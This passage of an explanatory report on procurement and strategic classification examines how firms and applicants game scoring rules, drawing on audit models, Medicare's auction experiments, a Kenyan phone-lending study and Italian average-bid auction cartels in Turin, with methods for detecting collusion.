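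But the town has to stick to the random rule. Once firms stop buying points, the town sees their true scores and would do better to accept exactly the firms that score 70 or above. If firms expect that, they will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg show that this temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. A public draw, or a law that requires one, would remove the temptation. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require equal treatment of applicants with identical features.

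Noisy measurement is another option, because the decider never sees the exact data and so cannot remove the noise. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, noisy measurement makes decisions more accurate and evens out the error rates of two groups that differ in how easily they can game the system.

A more recent paper, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), compares randomness with secrecy. In its model, the decider publishes a set of rules with the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each subject. The best mixture of rules can never be worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a mixture that always uses the same rule. The mixture is better when many unqualified subjects can manage to satisfy only one of the rules. If there are two equally likely rules, these subjects fail half the time, or do not try because a half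 chance of passing is not worth the effort.

In tests on three datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming costs were in a middle range. Adding more trees helped little. Hiding a fixed rule sometimes worked better than a mixture when subjects acted alone, but not once they pooled a few observations. The mixture kept its advantage because subjects already knew everything about it except which tree would be drawn next. This favours randomisation over secrecy in procurement, where several bidders may hire the same consultant.

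### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

A buyer that scores bids on a scale can also reduce gaming by making the fakeable part of the score count for less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show how far to go. In their model, the decider wants to match each subject's result to its true quality but sees only

reported score = true quality + m × weight × gaming ability

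The weight is how strongly the result depends on the reported score, and m is how easy the score is to game. Some firms are better at gaming than others, so a high score may reflect a firm's quality or its skill at gaming. As the weight increases, the score becomes less informative about quality.

They illustrate this with three weights. A naive decider sets a weight of 1 using data from before anyone gamed the score. After gaming starts, the decider re-estimates the weight and subjects adapt until the weight fits the data it produces, at, say, 0.7. But the best weight is lower still, say 0.6, because a small cut from 0.7 barely worsens the fit and slightly reduces the distortion in every score.

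The benefit of committing to a lower weight can be calculated in a simple case, where quality and gaming ability vary independently and by the same amount, and the score is just gameable enough for the weight to settle at 0.7. If ignoring the score gives an average squared error of 1, the naive weight gives 0.87, the settled weight gives 0.30 and a weight of 0.6 gives 0.27. Most of the improvement over the naive weight comes from allowing for gaming at all, and committing to the lower weight adds a little more.

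Che's buyer also underweights quality, but does so to reduce a strong firm's profit, while the buyer here wants more accurate scores. Both buyers are later tempted to raise the weight. After a round at 0.6, the data would support a weight of about 0.75, and a buyer that followed the data would end up back at 0.7. Competition makes the temptation harder to resist, because a bank that ignores useful information loses business to banks that use it. A public buyer seldom faces that pressure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a related method in a field experiment in Kenya.

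### Rewarding real effort

A firm can often raise its score by actually improving, though the discussion so far has treated every extra point as waste. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can make improving the best choice. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying homework answers raises only the homework mark.

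Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to both the test and the other part of a student's grade, while an hour of cheating adds 4 marks to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 4 to the other part alone. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both parts count equally, an hour of study adds 3 marks to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 2, so the student studies. Study remains the better choice as long as neither part counts for more than three quarters of the grade. But if an hour of study adds only 1.5 marks to each part, a student who splits the hour between cheating and copying gains 2 on each, and no set of weights can make study worthwhile.

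Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if subjects can swap the desired effort for some mix of other actions that improves their measured features, no sensible rule can prevent the swap. If they cannot, a simple weighted sum is enough. So a buyer gains more from choosing measures that all improve with real quality than from inventing a complicated formula. Two criteria that a firm must game separately, such as a site inspection and references from past clients, are better than two that the same consultant can write up.

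*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) makes a related argument for openness. Publishing an algorithm can make a feature that is merely correlated with good results count for less. Subjects then compete harder on the features that cause good results, which better subjects can improve more easily. Publishing can have this benefit even if gaming does not fall. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to subjects that do not fully know the rule or how their efforts affect their features. If bidders do not know which efforts the rule rewards, even well-chosen weights may not guide them.

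### How large a fine has to be

An audit changes what a false claim is worth. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G, an audit detects it with probability p, and a detected cheat loses the gain and pays a fine of F. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − p) × G − p × F ≤ 0

which gives

F ≥ G × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the chance of detection, p, is one half, a fine F equal to the gain G is enough to deter cheating. The fine must be nine times the gain if p is 0.1, and 49 times if p is 0.02. Equivalently, p must be at least G ÷ (G + F), so if the law caps the fine at twice the gain, the auditor must catch at least a third of the cheats.

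Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask which subjects an auditor should check when it cannot check all of them. In their model, some features come from official records and subjects report the rest, as people do when they apply for housing aid. Without audits, a fixed rule gets truthful reports only if it ignores everything that subjects report. Audits therefore let a decision-maker use helpful self-reported information that it would otherwise have to ignore.

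When everyone above a pass mark gets a place, the best audit policy is to give everyone who could have passed by lying the same chance of being checked. If some lies carried a lower risk than others, cheats would choose those. The auditor should always check reports that cannot be true, and never check anyone who could only have passed honestly.

Say 40 firms pass, 15 of which would have passed on official records alone, and the town can afford five audits. If it picks at random from all 40, each firm has a 12.5% chance of being audited, and the fine must be seven times the gain from lying. If it picks only from the 25 that could have lied, the chance rises to 20%, and a fine of four times the gain is enough.

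Choosing whom to audit is harder when only the top k subjects win, because the value of a lie then depends on everyone else's report. Finding the best audit policy is computationally intractable in general. But checking B of the k winners at random removes every incentive to lie if (1 + c) × B ÷ k is at least 1, where c is the fine as a multiple of the prize. This is the condition above with p = B ÷ k. If it doesn't hold, random checks can do worse than the best policy.

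A buyer with one contract to award has only one winner to check, so a liar loses the contract every time and the condition holds without any fine. However, the model assumes that an audit happens before the award and always finds the lie. Those assumptions may be realistic for a forged certificate, but not for a promise about next year's cleaning.

### Designing the score and the audit together

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the decider choose the scoring rule and the audits at the same time. In their model, cheating stops when

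p × (G + F) ≥ what the subject saves by faking instead of improving

If the subject has no honest way to pass and faking is free, this is the condition derived above. Otherwise, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In one of the paper's examples, with all sums multiplied by 100, acceptance is worth 100, honest improvement costs 60, the cheapest fake costs 20 and the fine is 100. Faking saves 40 compared with improving honestly, so a 20% chance of detection is enough, whereas the simpler formula would require 50%. The subject fakes its report if the chance is 5% and earns the credential honestly if it is 40%. Audits therefore deter cheating more easily when honest improvement costs less.

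The more weight a scoring rule gives a feature, the more a bidder gains by faking it, but a better audit lets the buyer safely give the feature more weight. This qualifies Frankel and Kartik's advice, since a buyer that can check a claim has less reason to underweight it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an audit is most valuable for a feature that predicts quality well, is easy to fake and has a maximum score. Many certificates and references in tenders fit this description.

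They also show that a decider can audit too much. Real audits sometimes flag honest subjects. Once the audit rate is high enough to stop the cheating, additional checks deter nobody and produce more false accusations. If the rate rises far enough, qualified subjects stop applying.

Few checks with a huge fine can deter as well as many checks with a moderate one, but the two affect honest subjects differently. A decider that bears none of the harm from false accusations prefers the largest fine allowed, because checks cost money. Once that harm counts, the best policy has more checks and smaller fines. In procurement, a wrongly accused firm might be excluded from all public contracts, so a buyer should not treat a harsher penalty as a harmless substitute for better detection.

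Some cheating may remain under the best policy, because deterring the last cheats can cost more than it is worth. If everyone faces the same audit rate, the remaining cheats are those with the least to lose if caught. The model also assumes that subjects know the audit rate. If secrecy leads them to expect fewer audits than there are, the audits deter less cheating.

### Where procurement differs

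The model fits a list of approved suppliers much better than a contract with one winner, because a firm wins a tender by outscoring its rivals rather than by reaching a pass mark. Suppose firm A has a true score of 75, firm B has 72, the contract is worth 100 to each and a point still costs 10. B can overtake A by buying four points for 40. A then has a reason to buy two, and so on. The buyer has no pass mark to raise, and the loser's spending is wasted too.

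*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) studies contests of this kind for a scarce item. As the number of contestants grows, the format of the best contest approaches winner-takes-all, but a plain winner-takes-all contest is still a poor approximation of the best one.

Collusion is a harder problem. Estornell and colleagues test their audit policies against a single liar among truthful subjects. Audits of winners would also miss decoy bidders. Randomisation and partial disclosure work by forcing a subject to choose which possible rule to prepare for, or to do the extra work of preparing for all of them. If there are two possible rules, an owner with two shill bidders can prepare one bid for each. One of those bids will fit if the buyer draws a single rule for the whole tender.

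Most of these models cover only one round, but bidders also face the same rule repeatedly. Repetition gives firms more chances to learn a secret rule, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that long-lived subjects could even game less for a while to mislead a decider that is learning how much to audit. But it also makes exclusion from future tenders a possible penalty. To deter a firm with a 10% chance of detection, exclusion would have to cost it as much as nine times what it gains by cheating. An established contractor may well have that much to lose, but a shill does not, because its owner can register another company.

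## Experiments with people facing known and hidden decision rules

The theory so far assumes that bidders work out what a rule rewards and respond fully. Experimenters can test this by writing a rule, paying people according to it and recording what they do. In past experiments, people found some weaknesses in the rules within ninety minutes, but often adjusted in the wrong direction when they had to guess a hidden rule.

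### An auction that let winners walk away

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for medical equipment used at home. In November 2009 its administrator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), held auctions in nine metropolitan areas to set the prices. CMS accepted the lowest bids until it had enough supply, then offered every winner the median of the winning bids. Winners could withdraw if they disliked the price.

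Suppose ten firms can each supply one unit, at costs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and CMS wants seven units. If every firm bids its cost, the winning bids run from 100 to 700 and the price is 400. The firms with costs of 500, 600 and 700 would lose money, so they withdraw and CMS gets four units. Now suppose the three firms with the highest costs bid 50 each. The winning bids become 50, 50, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400, so the price drops to 100 and only the firm with a cost of 100 will supply. If a fourth firm also bids 50, the price is 50 and CMS gets nothing.

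The firms that bid 50 risk nothing, because they can withdraw. Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2011), in *The CMS Auction*, prove that a firm never earns more by bidding below its cost than by bidding its cost. If the price turns out to be above its cost, a bid equal to its cost would have won anyway. Still, Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman present a model in which bids below cost are rational, and they report that many firms in the real Medicare auctions made them.

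Merlob and colleagues ran the auction with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of Maryland, in four sessions of 12 or 16 sellers. Each seller had one unit to sell, with a randomly drawn cost between 100 and 1,000, and the buyer wanted seven units. Sellers could bid between 50 and 1,050. A profit of 300 was worth $1 at Caltech and $2.40 at Maryland.

For comparison, the students also bid in an auction that paid every winner the lowest losing bid and did not allow withdrawals. Sellers in such an auction do best by bidding their true cost, because their bid affects whether they win but not how much they are paid. The experimenters also changed the price rule and the withdrawal rule one at a time. The table shows averages for the 12-seller sessions. The competitive price is the cost of the cheapest seller that the buyer doesn't need.

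| Price paid to winners | Can winners withdraw? | Units bought (of 7) | Price as a share of the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | No | 7.0 | 104% |
| Lowest losing bid | Yes | 5.8 | 84% |
| Median winning bid | No | 7.0 | 89% |
| Median winning bid (Medicare), first run | Yes | 4.2 | 70% |
| Median winning bid (Medicare), second run | Yes | 2.2 | 35% |

Over 138 rounds of the Medicare auction, including those with 16 sellers, the buyer got all seven units in three rounds and none in about one round in five. One bid in five was at or near the minimum, and sellers with high costs made most of these bids.

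Binding bids stopped this. Sellers with high costs bid the maximum instead, to avoid winning at a loss, and sellers on average bid about 170 above their costs. The buyer got its seven units, but partly because the students, unlike real firms, had to take part. Some had to sell below cost, and sellers as a group earned about two thirds of what they would have earned at the competitive price.

Changing only the price rule also helped, but some sellers still bid the minimum. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the Caltech sessions ran the auctions in a fixed order, with this one last. The students had already played three rounds of auctions under the Medicare rule, so some of the low bids may have been habit.

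To test whether sellers bid low out of spite, to spoil the price for others, the experimenters charged a fee for each bid. The low bids disappeared, which is evidence against spite, and sellers with high costs stayed out. Even without the low bids, the buyer under the Medicare rule still got fewer than four units on average, because the median price remained too low for many sellers.

### What Medicare changed

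CMS has since replaced the median, first with the highest winning bid and now with the 75th percentile of the winning bids. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the move to the 75th percentile among the changes in a rule published in late 2025, which applies it to the main product in each category. When CMS paid the highest winning bid, no winner received less than it had asked for. The new rule lowers prices, but up to about a quarter of the winners will again have bid more than the price, compared with up to half under the median.

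CMS has also made it more expensive to bid without intending to supply. Bidders must post a $50,000 bond, which they can lose if they turn down a contract. CMS has proposed doubling the bond in competitions for items delivered remotely, to deter "disingenuous bids". CMS may also ask a low bidder to show that its price is genuine. According to Foley & Lardner's *DMEPOS Competitive Bidding Structures* (2026), the evidence can include manufacturers' invoices, price lists and signed quotes, and an account of how the bidder will cover its costs and make a profit.

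A bond should work better than the fee used in the laboratory, because the fee cost every bidder money, including honest ones with a modest chance of winning, while a bond mainly penalizes firms that win and refuse to supply. The demand for invoices works like an audit before the award. Merlob and colleagues did not test the bond, the demand for invoices or the 75th percentile, so their results support the direction of the reform more than its details.

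### Scoring and averaging in the laboratory

Winning bidders in Medicare's auctions could withdraw before supplying anything. In construction, a buyer may lose more if a firm underestimates its costs, wins and then defaults halfway through the job. In *An Investigation of the Average Bid Mechanism for Procurement Auctions*, Chang, Chen and Salmon (2015) studied this problem in laboratory experiments with an auction that awards the contract to the bid closest to the average.

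A numerical example shows the case for averaging. Suppose a job will cost any firm 100, but five firms estimate 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and each adds a margin of 5. In a first-price auction, the firm that bids 85 wins the job and loses 15. In an average-bid auction, the average bid is 105, so the firm with the correct estimate wins and earns 5.

This works only while firms bid from their own estimates. Once they start trying to match each other's bids, any price they all bid is stable, even one far above 100. An experiment with people new to the rule may therefore make the rule look better than it is, because they may still be bidding from their estimates.

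Newcomers also struggle with scoring formulas. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) compared auctions on price alone or quality alone with three versions in which sellers offered both and a scoring formula picked the winner. Efficiency and the buyer's gain were lower than theory predicts in the auctions with formulas. The estimates suggest that complexity was the cause, since sellers had to choose price and quality together. Camboni and colleagues suggest that a buyer might do better with a simpler auction on quality alone.

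These sellers were making mistakes, not gaming the formula. But a formula that is hard to bid under also favours firms that can afford advisers.

### Hiding the quality scores

A buyer can publish its scoring formula but keep the quality scores secret. Haruvy and Katok tested this kind of secrecy in several laboratory experiments in *Increasing Revenue by Decreasing Information in Procurement Auctions*. Suppliers chose only their prices, but each also had a fixed quality that helped determine the winner. The experiments varied whether bidders knew one another's quality and whether they could see one another's prices. As the title indicates, a buyer can gain by giving bidders less information.

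In the school-cleaning tender, for example, firm B has nine more quality points than firm A, which has bid €1,000,000. If B knows this, it can work out that a price just under €1,176,500 wins, so it has no reason to go lower. If B does not know how far ahead it is on quality, it may cut its price further to be safe, and the town then pays less.

In theory, whether the buyer should hide the scores depends on the auction. *Information Disclosure in Open Non-Binding Procurement Auctions* (Stoll and Zoettl, 2012) reviews models of auctions in which the buyer need not take the lowest price. In one, by Gal-Or and colleagues, the buyer does better by telling bidders their quality when they all bid at the same time. In another, by Colucci and colleagues, the buyer should hide the scores if costs differ widely and quality has a small weight, and reveal them in the opposite case. Revealing the scores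 may help because a firm that knows it is behind may cut its price further.

This kind of secrecy limits the margin a strong firm can charge, but the experiments held quality fixed, so they could not show whether secrecy also stops a firm from exaggerating its quality. It would achieve little in an EU electronic auction, where B could watch its rank as it lowered its price and work out what its quality lead was worth.

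### Paying phone users in Kenya by formula

Digital lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend partly based on how applicants use their phones, and applicants have adapted. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a press report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

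They built an app to imitate such a lender and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial rules prevented them from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

The first stage measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks a participant received a flat payment, and in others the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to money as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else.

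From these weeks Björkegren and colleagues estimated a simple model of gaming:

behaviour shown = natural behaviour + (reward per unit ÷ cost of changing it)

An ordinary machine-learned rule leaves out the second term. It uses the behaviours that best predict, say, income during the flat-payment weeks, on the assumption that people will keep behaving the same way. The manipulation-resistant rule uses the weights that should predict best after people have responded to the rule.

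Such a rule does not have to stop people from gaming it, because if everyone sent ten fewer texts, the rule could add ten back for everyone. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences in how easily people can change their behaviour. These differences were large, with a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th. The remedy, also similar to the one in their model, is to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

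For example, in the ordinary version of the rule for income, each call made added about 0.6 cents to the payment and each text sent took off 0.4 cents. Given the estimated costs of changing behavior, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call. The resistant version kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for a text to about 0.1 cents, which would reduce texts by only about three a week. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to change.

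In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, to participants whose phone use made them look like a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone who does well on an intelligence test. Participants were assigned at random to a target, to an ordinary or resistant rule, and to having that rule hidden or disclosed. People facing a hidden rule learned only the target and the reward. The others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different behaviour.

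The table gives the typical error, measured as the root mean square gap between what the rule paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics:

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Moving from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed resistant one raised error by only 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The paper emphasises this second figure, which is the right one for an organisation that now relies on secrecy. Disclosing the resistant rule raised its own error by about 11%, so the better design removed more than half of the error that disclosure added. When both rules were disclosed, the resistant rule's advantage was statistically significant across all targets together, but not for income alone.

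Hiding the rule made it harder to game because people guessed badly at what it rewarded. When the rule was hidden, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded, compared with about 26% when people could see the formula. However, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to mean much.

In Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulation, by contrast, secrecy made the lender's decisions worse. The difference probably has to do with the pass mark. A borrower who slightly misjudges a hidden mark loses the whole loan, whereas the Kenyan payments rose and fell smoothly, so a small misjudgement changed a payment by only a few cents.

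The hidden rules were also better protected in the experiment than they could be by a lender or a government. Each challenge lasted a week. Björkegren and colleagues explain in their 2026 appendix that nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target. Participants could presumably still talk to one another.

They also chose targets partly because the two rules gave different results for them, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this favours rules that are easy to manipulate, so the gain from a resistant rule may be smaller elsewhere. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores, so even without gaming, a rule for either target could do little better than paying everyone the same amount.

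Few buyers could spend months measuring how easily people can change each feature, but they could ask people to estimate it. Björkegren and colleagues had 171 people, including researchers and online workers, predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. The predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. Using them to design a decision rule improved simulated results substantially for one of two targets and made almost no difference for the other. A procurement office could ask experienced bid writers which quality criteria are easiest to game, and give those less weight.

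The more common approach is to keep the rule secret and re-estimate it as people adapt. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this nearly matched the resistant rule after about four updates and then got worse again. In another simulation, meant to show how badly retraining can go, the weight on the easiest behaviour to fake kept swinging between high and low. Each updated rule fitted the latest data well, then failed as soon as people responded.

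### Stakes, experience and accomplices

Short experiments may understate gaming. In the 12-seller Medicare sessions, the share of bids at the minimum rose from 12% in the first run to 26% in the second. Between the two runs, the students played a version that showed them everyone's costs and bids, so they may have learned from that as well as from practice. Firms that bid every month for years have far more time to learn.

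The Kenyan rewards averaged less than $4 a week under the disclosed rules, which was realistic for phone lending because the digital loans they imitated were only about $4.80. In the model, the change in behaviour is proportional to the reward. The experiment roughly supports this for the amounts it tried, but those were far smaller than the value of a building contract. With that much at stake, a firm can hire a consultant or forge a certificate, which may change how hard it is to game the rules.

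Reputation was also missing. A student who bid 50 and withdrew faced the same rules in the next round, whereas a real supplier might lose its bond or the buyer's trust. That risk could make real firms, especially those that depend on public contracts, more careful than the students.

None of these experiments let one person control several bids. Each student at Caltech and Maryland had only one role, and participants in Kenya had no rivals, because one person's payment did not reduce anyone else's. The results therefore provide little evidence about shills, decoy bidders or cartels. The man with the 30 SIM cards was closer to that kind of bidder, since he could apply as 30 different people and had months to compare the answers.

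## Auction records from Italy, where the bid nearest an average won

Unlike the participants in those experiments, some construction firms in northern Italy controlled dozens of bids in auctions that gave the contract to a bid near the average. Confessions and police wiretaps from Turin show how they did it, and records of later auctions suggest that the practice was widespread.

### Why Italy stopped taking the lowest price

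Bidders for Italian public works offer a discount on the reserve price. After large corruption scandals, a 1994 reform replaced most official discretion with rigid procedures and required buyers to award most works on price alone. Decarolis (2013) recounts in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* that unreliable contractors then won with discounts they could not afford. The government first demanded larger deposits from firms that won with very high discounts. It then changed the award rule, which took its lasting form in 1998.

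The Italian rule used a calculation to decide which bids were too low to be reliable, so that officials could not use that reason to throw out a favoured firm's rivals. Until June 2006 the rule was compulsory for almost all works contracts with a reserve price below €5 million. Conley and Decarolis (2016) report in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* that buyers used it for 80% of public works contracts, worth €10 billion a year.

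The rule has four steps:

1. The buyer ranks the bids from the lowest discount to the highest.
2. It sets aside the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of bids and averages the rest. This is the first mean.
3. It averages the remaining discounts that lie above the first mean. This is the second mean.
4. The highest discount strictly below the second mean wins, and the winner receives the price it bid. A draw settles ties.

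Conley and Decarolis give the example of 50 bidders who offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50% off the reserve price. The buyer sets aside the five lowest and five highest discounts. The remaining discounts, from 6% to 45%, average 25.5%, and those above that average, from 26% to 45%, average 35.5%. The bidder offering 35%, just below the second average, wins and receives 65% of the reserve price. In a first-price auction, the bidder offering 50% would have won and received half the reserve price.

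### Why one bid per firm leads to no discount

If each firm submits a single bid, the only equilibrium is for all of them to offer no discount. If they all offered 10%, both means would be 10% and a draw would decide the winner. One firm could then cut its discount to zero and win at the full reserve price. Its bid would fall in the lowest tenth, which the rule leaves out of the averages but does not exclude from the auction, so the means would stay at 10% and the firm would have the only bid below them.

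The same move works against any other shared discount above zero. Once everyone is at zero, a firm cannot go lower, and if it offers a discount the rule eliminates it. The buyer therefore pays the full reserve price to a firm chosen by lot. (Morocco's reference price, by contrast, has no equilibrium at all.)

A firm with several bids can do better. With 50 bids at a zero discount and a reserve price of €300,000, each bid brings in €6,000 on average, so a firm that controls seven of them can expect €42,000. But if it raises one bid slightly above zero and the other six further, it wins the whole contract for almost €300,000. The rule discards only the five highest bids, so the sixth high bid remains and raises the second mean to its own level. The bid just above zero is then the highest one below that mean, so it wins. In general, a group needs to control a tenth of all the bids plus two to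 do this.

Most bids in Turin were discounts of between 17% and 18%, and everyone in the market knew this, partly because buyers published past results. Suppose 43 independent firms bid in that range and a group submits seven more bids. Conley and Decarolis calculate that the group can be sure of winning with one bid at 18.1% and six of at least 56%. One of the six survives the trimming and raises the first mean to about 18.5%, above every other remaining bid. The second mean is then 56%, and the group's 18.1% bid wins because it is the highest discount below that mean.

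Pushing the threshold down takes more bids than pushing it up. A discount of 18% can rise to 100% but can fall only to zero, so each low bid moves the average less than a high bid can. The winning bid must also be above the first mean.

The law allowed each firm only one bid per auction. A firm that wanted more had to find partners or set up shills, which needed different majority shareholders and had to meet financial and technical requirements of their own.

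### Eight cartels in Turin

In April 2008 a Turin court ruled on 276 roadworks auctions that the city had held between 2000 and 2003. The court documents identify 95 firms in eight cartels. The Turin court sentenced 29 of them, and other courts dealt with most of the rest. The police had recorded calls and e-mails for almost three years, and several defendants confessed. One of them, Bruno Bresciani, received seven years in prison for rigging 94 auctions and for related crimes. He said that firms from southern Italy had been taking the work in Turin and that "they used to come with 20, 30 or 40 bids".

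The cartels made up roughly a tenth of the firms in the market but won about two thirds of the 276 auctions, and about 80% of all auctions in the surrounding region of Piedmont. Members called their extreme bids "supporting bids". In one auction with 56 bidders, most discounts were close to 18%, but the nine highest were well above the rest, and several of them came from the cartel that won.

The cartels competed with one another, and sometimes their efforts cancelled out. If one pushed the average up while another pushed it down, an independent firm that bid the usual 17% or 18% could win.

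Conley and Decarolis used this case to try out statistical tests on groups already known to have colluded, which is rarely possible. One of their tests, of joint entry, counts how often a given number of suspects bid in the same auction and compares this with groups of firms that have similar capital, legal qualifications and distance from the work. Up to 16 of the 19 members of the most successful cartel bid together, while comparable groups seldom had more than ten members in one auction. Auctions with only two, three or four of the cartel's members were also unusually rare, as one would expect if members stayed away when they had too few bids to move the threshold.

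The other test removes a suspected group's bids and recalculates the first mean. If the mean falls much more than it does when a comparable group's bids are removed, the suspected group was pushing it up. The test is repeated over several auctions because any group can submit unusual bids in a single auction.

The entry test detected all eight cartels and the bid test detected six. One of the two it missed had coordinated its bids only occasionally, and the court had punished it more lightly. The other had a few regular winners that bid normally, while its supporting bidders came and went. The bid test covered the members that bid together most often, so it included only the winners.

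In the *Web Appendix for Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, Conley and Decarolis also checked the tests for false alarms. For each cartel, they built comparable groups of firms that the court had not linked to any cartel. For six cartels, the entry test wrongly flagged at most 2% of these groups, and for the other two it flagged 8% and 9%. The bid test flagged fewer than 5% when it used four or more auctions.

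### Groups that no court had named

They then applied the tests to 802 average-bid auctions for roadworks, which counties and municipalities in five northern regions held between 2005 and 2010. They could not test every possible group among thousands of firms, so they used the Turin cartels to learn which links between firms, such as shared staff and subcontracts, predict collusion. They used these links to identify 49 candidate groups with at least four members.

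The entry test flagged 42 of these groups, with 408 firms, and the bid test flagged five of the 42. If an auction counts as affected when at least five members of one flagged group bid in it, the 42 groups affected 64% of auctions and the five affected 34%. If three members are enough, the shares rise to 79% and 43%. Conley and Decarolis put the share at "no less than 30 percent".

The lower figures are safer because firms that often subcontract to each other may have innocent reasons to enter the same auctions, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for bids that repeatedly move the average. Even so, an auction counts as affected when a suspicious group took part in large numbers, which does not prove that the group changed the winner.

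The data also include 232 first-price auctions for similar work:

| | Average-bid auctions | First-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of auctions | 802 | 232 |
| Average number of bidders | 51 | 7 |
| Average winning discount | 13% | 29% |
| Average gap between the winning discount and the next one below | 0.2 points | 5.1 points |

Average-bid auctions drew far more bidders than first-price auctions but produced less than half the discount. Bids in average-bid auctions also had little to do with costs. Firms far from the work site offered smaller discounts in first-price auctions, as one would expect, but not under the average rule. The contract therefore often goes to a firm that is not the cheapest producer. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, gives lower-bound estimates of 11% to 41% for the resulting loss of efficiency.

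Conley and Decarolis count 774 firms that stopped bidding when buyers switched to first-price auctions. Of these, 159, or 21%, belonged to the 42 flagged groups. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 744, which gives the same percentage.) They argue that many of these firms were shills, which are useless when the lowest price wins. In a few cases, two firms at the same street address had bid together in almost every average-bid auction they entered, but only one of them bid in first-price auctions.

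However, the 21% is a poor estimate of the share of shills. Flagged groups also contained real firms, which may have left because they could not compete on price. Roughly half of the firms in flagged groups left, about the same share as among other firms. If the groups had been full of shills, more of their members should have left.

### Who gained from the rigging

Conley and Decarolis conclude that, unlike most cartels, these groups saved the buyer money, because without them every firm would have offered no discount. The average winning discount of 13.4% on an average reserve price of €312,000 comes to about €42,000 per auction. They therefore argue that the authorities should not automatically punish such coordination.

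In a typical auction with 51 bidders, 17 of them from flagged groups, the groups' bidding cuts an independent firm's expected revenue by about a quarter. If all the firms had bid zero, each would have had a 1.96% chance of winning. With the groups active, an independent firm's chance drops to about 1.7%, and it receives 13.4% less if it wins.

The €42,000 figure depends entirely on the prediction of zero discounts, and discounts in the recorded average-bid auctions were far from zero. Conley and Decarolis acknowledge that firms might bid near the usual range even when no group is present, because they can't tell in advance whether one will be. In the bid tests, the two cartels with the most wins in Turin appear to have raised the average discount, while three others appear to have lowered it. A buyer that can change a bad auction rule is better off changing it than getting honest bids under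 it.

### What Turin got for the lowest price

The city of Turin made that change in January 2003, after the collusion became public, and the county of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged both decisions in court, which kept other administrations from making the change until 2006. Decarolis used this delay to compare Turin with similar administrations that had to keep the average-bid rule.

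| Effect of switching to first-price auctions | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the reserve price | +13 points | +8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the reserve price | +6 points | about a third of the city's increase, not significant |
| Delay, as a share of the contractual time | +28 points | about a third of the city's increase, not significant |
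| Time needed to award the contract | +24 to 34 days | +35 to 59 days |

The city got much lower prices, but extra payments during the work used up almost half of the saving. This fits the theory that a lowest-price rule favours firms willing to default or renegotiate. Penalties for delay were small and rarely enforced, and the guarantees firms had to provide usually covered only about a fifth of the reserve price.

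The county did better on overruns and delays, and Decarolis links this to its longer checks of bids. Before an award, a buyer's engineers can ask a bidder to justify its price and reject the bid if the answer is poor. In a later sample of Italian first-price auctions, they rejected the highest discount about 10% of the time. Bidders who expect such checks offer smaller discounts, which may be why the county's prices fell by less. But the comparison involves only two administrations, which differed in other ways. For example, counties have smaller budgets and less room to absorb overruns.

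The price effect is the firmest of these results, since the effects on overruns and delays are no longer statistically significant when Decarolis allows for separate trends in each administration. Even with overruns included, the final cost fell by about 8% of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. The longer checks cost at most about €19,000 in engineers' wages. Turin therefore got a better deal by choosing the lowest price and doing some checking than by choosing the bid nearest the average.

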